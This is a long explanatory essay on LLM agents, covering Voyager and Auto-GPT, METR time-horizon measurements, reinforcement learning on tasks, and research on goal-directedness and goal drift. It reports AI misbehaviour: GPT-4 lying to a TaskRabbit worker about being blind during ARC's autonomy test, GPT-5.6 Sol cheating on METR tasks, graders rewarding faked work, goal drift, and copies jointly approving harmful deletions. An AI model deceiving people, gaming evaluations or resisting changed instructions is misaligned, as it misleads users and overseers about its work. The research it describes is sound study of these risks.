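Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with their own Minecraft versions of ReAct, Reflexion and Auto-GPT. Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as the next best agent. It made its first wooden tools 15.3 times as fast, and it was the only agent to make diamond tools, though in just one of three runs.

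In a test of the library, each agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and made three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass.

| Agent | Attempts completed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 0 |
| Reflexion | 0 |
| Auto-GPT | 0 |
| Auto-GPT with Voyager's library | 4 |
| Voyager without its library | 11 |
| Voyager | 12 |

The library helped Auto-GPT, which had completed nothing without it. But Voyager did almost as well without the library as with it, so most of its lead over Auto-GPT must have come from elsewhere, probably from how it wrote, ran and checked its code. The library mainly reduced the prompting Voyager needed, from about 30 rounds per task to about 20. That fits Xiao's objection, which was about cost, although 12 attempts are too few to measure the reduction precisely.

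Minecraft is also unusually well suited to saving programs for reuse. Its rules stay the same, so a program that makes a pickaxe once will work again, and the software can check exactly what is in the character's inventory. A saved program for booking a hotel might stop working as soon as the site moved a button. World of Bits saved copies of web pages because of this same problem.

### What became of the two projects

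Nakajima kept revising BabyAGI. A later version, BabyCatAGI, which E2B lists at about 300 lines of code, creates its task list once at the start and then works through it. This stops the list from growing without limit, but the agent can't add a task when it learns something new. BabyCatAGI also has a search tool, and it records which tasks depend on which others so that the model receives the results it needs.

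In September 2024, Nakajima archived the original program and replaced it with a new one under the same name. The current BabyAGI stores functions in a database. When a user asks for something new, it looks for a suitable function to reuse and has the model write one if there is none. This applies Voyager's approach to general software. Nakajima describes it as an experiment by someone who has never held a job as a developer, and warns against using it for serious work.

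Auto-GPT grew into a company, with Richards as its chief executive. In *The Future of Work*, a talk about the project's plans, Richards, Naihin and van der Leer (2023) gave the example of filling in a spreadsheet of sales leads. Their aims included measuring progress and making agents safe. In September 2024, the team moved the original agent into a folder called "classic" and turned to a new platform where users build and run their own agents. According to AutoGPT's *Introduction*, the old agent no longer receives security support, fixes, or updates to the software it depends on.

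The project's popularity outlasted the program that first made it popular. Good First Issue's *Significant Gravitas* lists 184,310 stars for the repository and shows that work on the code was continuing in May 2026. Many of those stars must date from the weeks when people left Auto-GPT running overnight to see what it would do.

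## Why long tasks failed, and what training changed

Auto-GPT's overnight runs failed so often partly because each added step lowers the chance of finishing a task without an error. Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of earlier steps, and errors can't be repaired. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
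|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing a task of roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) steps. That is about 14 steps at 95%, 69 at 99% and 690 at 99.9%. An improvement that makes little difference on a ten-step task can therefore turn a 200-step task from one the agent usually fails into one it usually completes.

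Agents can repair some of their errors, though, and the formula leaves this out. If the hotel agent opens the wrong hotel's page, it can go back. Suppose it notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors. The chance that a step does lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r), so the agent completes the task with probability

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

With p at 95% and r at 80%, this gives 61% over 50 steps, the same as for an agent that made a fifth as many errors and repaired none. The real gain is smaller because repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong. The agent also can't repair some errors, such as paying for the wrong non-refundable room.

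An agent's earlier mistakes also stay in its context and can make recovery harder. ReAct agents that had just repeated a useless command tended to repeat it again.

### Tests of autonomy in 2023

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The *GPT-4 System Card* reported that the model was ineffective at this in ARC's preliminary experiments, which used early versions with no further training for the task.

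The best-known part of the test involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with one. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

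Retellings also often leave out how much the researchers helped. GPT-4 couldn't browse the web by itself, so a researcher operated the browser for it. A researcher also suggested using TaskRabbit. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a lie when that served its task, but much weaker evidence that it could have hired anyone without help.

ARC Evals, the ARC team that later became the independent non-profit METR, followed this with a broader study. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave 12 tasks to four agents built from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person. The agents completed only the easiest tasks but made some progress on others. The researchers cautioned that these results didn't rule out agents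 succeeding in the near future.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested more ordinary work the same year in *WebArena*. They built working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code, and wrote 812 tasks for them. Software checked whether the agent had achieved the right result, so the agent could take any route. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. Some failures came from giving up too soon. When the prompt told the agent to stop if a task looked impossible, it abandoned 54.9% of the possible tasks.

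### A half-life for agents

A success rate on a fixed set of tasks doesn't show how an agent would do on longer ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) therefore timed skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then had agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

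An agent's time horizon measures how hard a task it can do, based on how long the task takes a person. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance. If h is the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds at a task of length t with probability

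S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the pⁿ rule with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If developers halve the failure rate per minute, the horizon doubles at every success rate.

The hypothesis also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, a 90% horizon of 9 minutes, and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. Kwa and colleagues had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts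 that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

Claude Opus 4.5 fitted a constant failure rate much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's time horizons for it on the original set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon, but with a constant failure rate it would have been 93 minutes.

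By February 2026, Ord had given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the timescale. Setting k = 1 gives Ord's original model, while a lower value means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on and a higher one means that it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. This seemed to show that agents become less likely to fail the further they get, and that people do so even more strongly. Ord had expected the unusually wide gap for Opus 4.5 to show up as a lower k, but Hamilton's estimate was about the same as for other agents. Ord found this puzzling and suspected noise.

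A more basic problem with this reading is that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent and half are easy, and it fails at a constant rate on each kind, with a half-life of one hour on the hard tasks and ten hours on the easy ones.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 93% | 72% |
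| 2 hours | 25% | 87% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 76% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 57% | 29% |

If every task had the same constant failure rate, going from four hours to eight would reduce the overall success rate from 41% to 17%. It falls only to 29%, because by then nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. The failure rate seems to decline, though it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

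METR's data suggest that such differences are large. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The outcome therefore often depends on something about the task that doesn't vary from one attempt to the next.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that rises, falls or stays constant within each task. Repeated attempts can help distinguish these cases. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of succeeding on both of two attempts at a task equals the chance of succeeding once at a task of the same difficulty that is twice as long. This holds for hard and easy tasks alike,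 so it also holds for a mixture. If the rate falls, two successes are as rare as one success on a task *more* than twice as long.

Zhao found no model in METR's data that clearly showed a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the original data, the estimates suggested a rising rate, as one might expect if errors compound. With METR's enlarged set of tasks, they suggested a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The method also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones and that repeated attempts are independent, and the data can't confirm either assumption. Zhao adds that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, with the author checking the results. The analysis therefore casts doubt on the falling rate without establishing that the rate rises.

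So the ratio of one tenth is evidence that tasks don't all have the same failure rate, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 gets more or less reliable as it works. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to find that out.

The shape of the curve matters most for tasks where a failure would be serious. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. An agent's 50% horizon is therefore of little help to someone who wants to let it spend money with only a 1% risk of failure.

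### Reinforcement learning on whole tasks

Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which correspond to p and r above. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which rewards an agent for getting a task done, can improve both. WebGPT's developers had instead rewarded it for answers that people preferred.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. The developers put the model in a sandbox with the program's code and have it attempt the repair several times. Because software picks the model's tokens partly at random, the attempts differ. A grader, often an automatic test, then gives each trajectory a score such as 1 for a working program and 0 for a broken one. If attempt i earns the score rᵢ and the average score is r̄, a simple version of the method gives the attempt an advantage of

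Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens the model wrote in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. It leaves the observations out of this adjustment because they came from the environment. The developers then repeat the process with other tasks. In 2024, DeepSeek published a widely used variant, group relative policy optimisation, that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores.

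If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Agents like those in World of Bits had this problem because they started from random attempts. A trained language model succeeds much more often from the start. If it succeeds at a task just 5% of the time, 64 attempts have a 96% chance of including at least one success. The model also learns nothing from tasks it always completes, so developers need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

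Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to recover from its mistakes. Human demonstrations tend to show how to do a task properly, so a model that imitates them may see few examples of what to do after a mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning makes its own mistakes. If it breaks the program, reads the error message and repairs the damage, the whole trajectory can still earn a reward of 1, and training makes that sort of repair more likely.

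But a single score for hundreds of actions doesn't distinguish the useful ones from the rest. A successful trajectory may contain pointless searches or a lucky guess, and training reinforces those too. The grader rewards only what it checks. If it checks for a refundable room in Lisbon under €150, it won't penalise an agent that cancelled the user's other reservation on the way. It can even reward an agent for cheating. Developers also need an environment they can reset after each attempt, such as a copy of a booking site.

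The need for a grader also affects which skills improve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer. The method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

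### From computer use to the agents of 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of computer use, which let developers have Claude 3.5 Sonnet control a screen. Anthropic warned that the feature was still error-prone. On OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks in ordinary computer programs, the model scored 14.9% working from screenshots alone, while people scored about 72%.

OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which used a model trained partly by reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that the model scored 38.1% on OSWorld and 58.1% on WebArena, where less than two years earlier the best GPT-4 agent had scored 14.41%. Operator handed control back to the user for steps such as logging in.

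Other products of 2025 were more specialised. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February, worked on a programmer's files through a command line. OpenAI's deep research, also released in February, searched the web for many minutes and wrote a report. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with Operator's ability to control a browser.

By autumn 2026, the most capable models could do all of these kinds of work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra, which it released that September. Once it has a goal, OpenAI says, Astra can fill in forms, update records, work in spreadsheets, build a website, and install and troubleshoot software largely on its own. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use, OpenAI reports these results:

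| Model | Score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 75 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | About 40 minutes |

These scores aren't comparable with Operator's 38.1% on the original OSWorld. The time per task fell by nearly half, a larger change than in the success rate. Astra did worse, at 41.4%, on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of multi-step workflows.

The scaffold still matters a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% on it with a standard scaffold that discarded its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with one that let it keep its reasoning.

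Spending has changed too. In 2023, Xiao estimated that a fifty-step run of Auto-GPT cost $14.40. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own staff, puts the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices.

### Time horizons in 2026

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates of the 50% horizon as of April.

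| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes to locate a horizon precisely, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest in the set. METR (2026) had already enlarged the set in January from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

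The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June were even harder to interpret. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task, and people review any runs in which it may have cheated by finding a way to score without doing the work as intended. Metavert reports that Sol cheated on some tasks and that its horizon depends on how METR counts those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
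|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The range can be this wide because a small change in the success rate on the longest tasks can change the horizon a lot. Opus 4.5's curve, for example, was so flat that its 50% horizon was 10.7 times its 80% horizon. An agent with an equally flat curve that completed half of all 16-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If it completed 80% of them, its 50% horizon would be about 171 hours, far longer than almost any task in the set. Because the set has so few long tasks, reclassifying a few runs can have this effect. Leaving the runs out can also skew the estimate, since the agent might have failed some of those tasks if it had attempted them honestly.

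On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The agents did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

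METR's week-long tasks differ from a week of ordinary office work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges much of the first point. Software can score its tasks automatically, and few of them penalize mistakes or require working with others. The people it times are skilled but new to the task, so someone who already knows the code would often be faster. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and gives users little information about reliability.

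Figures from inside AI companies support some of this criticism. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. That is rapid improvement, but the 50% horizon on this work is still closer to two hours than to a week. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

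Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's trend projects horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Part of the gap probably comes from whose working time is measured, since a company's own experts may need a tenth of the time that METR's newcomers do, but a factor of ten doesn't account for all of it.

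Agents are similarly unreliable on everyday tasks. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* relays TechCrunch's account of ShellBench, a test with emails, calendars, receipts and out-of-date information. Its designers ran every task three times under identical conditions. Astra, the highest-scoring agent, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. Across all agents, about 10% of the attempts that produced a generally correct result still broke at least one safety requirement, which a grader that checked only the result would have missed.

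## Whether an agent built from a language model has a goal

If an agent completes a task once and then fails it under identical conditions, it's reasonable to doubt that it was pursuing the goal. It may only have been writing what someone pursuing the goal would write. The hotel agent's choice at the Cedro fits both explanations, because a person who wanted a refundable room would also have turned down the cheaper rate. The difference matters in practice only if it affects the agent's behaviour. It is most likely to do so when an action stops having its usual effect, or when the agent's context is full of actions that served some other goal.

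### Models that imitate agents

A language model learns from documents, and people wrote most of those documents to achieve something. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can predict such text better if it infers what the author believes and wants. Inferring that the writer of a complaint letter wants a refund, for example, helps the model predict the rest of the letter. Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs and goals, and that these representations shape what the models write, much as a person's intentions shape what they say.

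Andreas illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by one imaginary author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements (A), a third believed another (B), and the rest believed both sets, including the statements that contradicted each other. A small network learned to predict the articles without information about who wrote them. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both sets. A simple classifier identified the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time.

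Andreas concludes that the network as a whole isn't an agent, because the beliefs in its text change from one article to the next. But in the right internal state, it writes like an author with consistent beliefs.

On this view, the goal of booking a refundable room belongs to a character that the prompt calls up, a conscientious assistant. With another prompt, the same model could play a hotelier trying to fill non-refundable rooms. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) calls the model and its sampling software a simulator, and the characters simulacra. According to the paper, a chatbot acts, but it doesn't act *for itself*. The paper concedes that this distinction starts to look "a little moot" once the role-play can affect the world, for example by sending email.

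Andreas was describing models trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks rewards a model for writing a program that works, whether or not any human author would have written it that way. This training could give the model goals that depend less on which character it is playing, but experiments are needed to show whether it has.

### The intentional stance and a causal test

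According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. Dennett called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. For example, someone who knows that the hotel agent wants a refundable room under €150 can predict that it will skip cheaper non-refundable rates at every hotel, without knowing anything about tokens or probabilities.

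Some things produce a useful result by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size. The paper defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Because of ice, it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

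0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time. The cheese hasn't moved, but a mouse that wants it and has had time to learn about the ice should now set off to the left. A mouse with a mere habit of going right will keep doing so and find the cheese only 30% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by replacing the heater with a cooler. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on and makes the room colder, so it isn't an agent by this test, although it was one under Franklin and Graesser's definition. The thermostat together with its design process does pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about most policies trained by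 reinforcement learning, since the training process would adapt to a changed environment but the finished policy would not.

A web agent is a less clear case because its parameters are frozen while its context keeps changing. Suppose the booking site changes its "Book" button so that it only saves a room to a wish list. A script that replays recorded clicks would press the button and stop. The hotel agent would press it, read "Saved to your list", and probably look for another way to pay. It would have adapted, without retraining, to a change in what its action does. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, call this contextual adaptation and attribute it to language models but not to thermostats.

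The agent can pass only if the change shows up in an observation, and even then it may repeat the failed action, as the acting-only agent did in the knife game. Passing rules out a fixed habit, but it doesn't refute the imitation view, because a good imitation of a determined traveller would also look for another button.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For one decision with n options, it is

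MEG = max over β of the average of log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)

Here π_β is the predicted behaviour of a system pursuing the goal. In situation s, it takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected value of a), so a larger β means more skilful pursuit. The average is over the system's actual behaviour.

If a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves towards it 80% of the time, the best-fitting β also predicts 80%. This gives an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well.

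The researchers tried the measure on simple simulated agents that had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. The score fell when the agents acted more randomly. It also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal area, because reaching a larger area is easier and so is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. None of the agents used a language model, and the measure may be impractical to calculate in complicated environments.

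MacDermott and colleagues also warn against applying the measure to a language model's own text. With a flexible enough choice of goals, any predictable system can be said to aim at exactly the output it produces. For the hotel agent, researchers would instead measure whether a suitable booking exists afterwards.

A low score could simply mean that an agent lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

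GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R_c the result it would get by using its abilities fully. If random stacking gave a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities gave 18 cm, and the model built one of 17 cm, its score would be 0.67. (These heights are invented.)

In one of their tasks, the model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with an error of around 10% each time. The researchers first tested how accurately the model measured a block when that was its only task. They used those errors to simulate the towers it could have built, and compared them with the towers it did build. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

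Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In a task that required two towers of equal height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but still fell well short of what it could do.

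The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a lasting property of the model and not just the character that one prompt produces. It's less clear what that property is. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could then have a competing goal instead of a weak one. Persistence is ambiguous too, since some of the weaker models kept measuring only because they were stuck in a loop. The tests left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

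### Goal drift

The imitation view suggests that an agent should be easy to divert over a long run, because as its context fills with actions that serve another goal, the most natural continuation is more such actions. Researchers use the term *goal drift* for a gradual departure from the original goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for goal drift in a simulated investment firm. The agent traded stocks with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Emails and news articles pushed it towards profit instead, without directly instructing it to change. The drift score measures how far the percentage of its budget invested in line with its goal fell compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

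When the goal was stated plainly, the four models tested scored between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit. A much more emphatic instruction, stating that this was the agent's only goal, removed nearly all of the drift.

The emphatic instruction wasn't enough to prevent drift when the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments showed no drift in any of 240 runs, some of which included more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking, but it sometimes failed to sell all of its old shares. At the end of runs that also included pressure, GPT-4o mini's stated goal, like its trades, usually no longer matched its instructions.

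To find what caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length. The agents mostly drifted much less, so the distance from the original instruction couldn't explain the drift. The researchers then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier actions with meaningless text. The more of this text the context contained, the more the agents drifted. They seemed to be copying their own history, like ReAct agents repeating a failed command. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

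In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models. Under pressure alone, all except GPT-4o mini kept pursuing profit for 30 steps. The researchers then had the other models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. In a separate test, they changed the goal in the agent's standing instructions after 15 steps of its own work.

| Model | Taking over from an agent that had drifted | Goal changed midway |
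|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the original goal | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but struggled to pursue it | Usually switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Continued the drift | Switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept the old goal. Each result comes from about ten runs, and a preliminary experiment in a simulated emergency room suggests that the results depend heavily on the setting. Some apparent drift was probably confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini resisted drift reliably only when its prompt stated explicitly that it had to reinvest the money in its existing shares as well.

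Even so, when given the same history in these tests, Qwen3-235B behaved much as the imitation view would predict, while GPT-5.1 followed its instructions even though they conflicted with the pattern in its context. A language model therefore doesn't have to continue such a pattern, and how readily it does so probably depends on its training.

### Erratic and consistent failures

If an agent competently pursued the wrong goal, its failures should resemble one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same problem at least 30 times. They divided the error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts:

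error = bias² + variance

An agent's "error-incoherence" is the share of its total error that comes from variance. Suppose a piece of software has two tests, and two agents each pass half of them on average. The agent that always passes the first test and always fails the second has an incoherence of 0, while the agent that passes each test half the time has an incoherence of 0.5.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. Errors became more erratic as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because on the same software task, runs with more actions were more erratic than shorter ones, although the two groups had similar scores. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest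 questions were, if anything, more erratic.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their measure only partly supports this, because bias isn't the same as a wrong goal. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is therefore p. An agent that never passes scores 0 whether it is pursuing a different goal or can't do the task. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, probably because it lacked the ability.

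The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the models' training hadn't meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that consistent errors will dominate as models become more capable. This can happen, for example, when a grader can't tell a finished job from a faked one.

### Safety questions that depend on the answer

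Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server, and it deletes a customer database. The data is gone whether the agent wanted the space or the model was imitating a careless administrator. Backups, restricted permissions and a rule that a person must approve deletions help equally in both cases, because none of them depends on why the agent issued the command. A developer also doesn't need to settle whether an agent has goals to measure how often it deletes the wrong thing in a test environment.

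The answer matters more for what happens after a failure. If a bad goal came from the context, restarting with an empty context may remove it. But the goal could also spread when one agent hands its work to another, as it did from GPT-4o mini to Qwen3. If training put the goal into the model's parameters, it can return in the next run and in every copy of the model. Behaviour in a single run may not show whether the goal came from the context or from training. When Qwen3 kept its old goal after the researchers had changed its instructions, it looked just like an agent refusing correction, but it may have been following its own earlier pattern. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore proposes examining a model's internal representations as well as its actions.

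Menon and colleagues note that an agent that resists drifting from its goal may be harder to correct, and that drift currently limits how long an agent could keep up a deception.

Whether an agent has a goal also affects whether copies of its model can check one another's work. Suppose five copies review the command to delete the database, and each wrongly approves such a command 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will approve it only once in 100,000 cases. But if they share a goal that the deletion serves, all five may approve it every time.

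## When the instruction leaves something out

Even an agent with no goal of its own can delete the wrong database if the user didn't mention which one to leave alone. The user who asked for a hotel, for example, didn't rule out a dormitory bed or tell the agent to keep their other reservations. Nobody can list everything they would mind losing, and people often realize they cared about something only after it is gone.

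*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request *underspecified* when the request and the available context together don't determine which series of actions the user wants. Whether a request is underspecified therefore depends on the setting. For example, a user might ask an agent to "delete the old branch" (a branch is a separate line of work on a program's code). The request is clear if the project has only one old branch, but if it has four, the agent has to guess which one the user means.

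A text generator has the same gaps to fill, but its user can read a wrong answer and ignore it. By the time the user sees an agent's wrong guess, it may be a deleted file or a sent message. Suppose the agent interprets a request correctly with probability q, a wrong action costs L, and a question to the user costs c. Guessing costs (1 − q) × L on average, so the agent should ask when

(1 − q) × L > c

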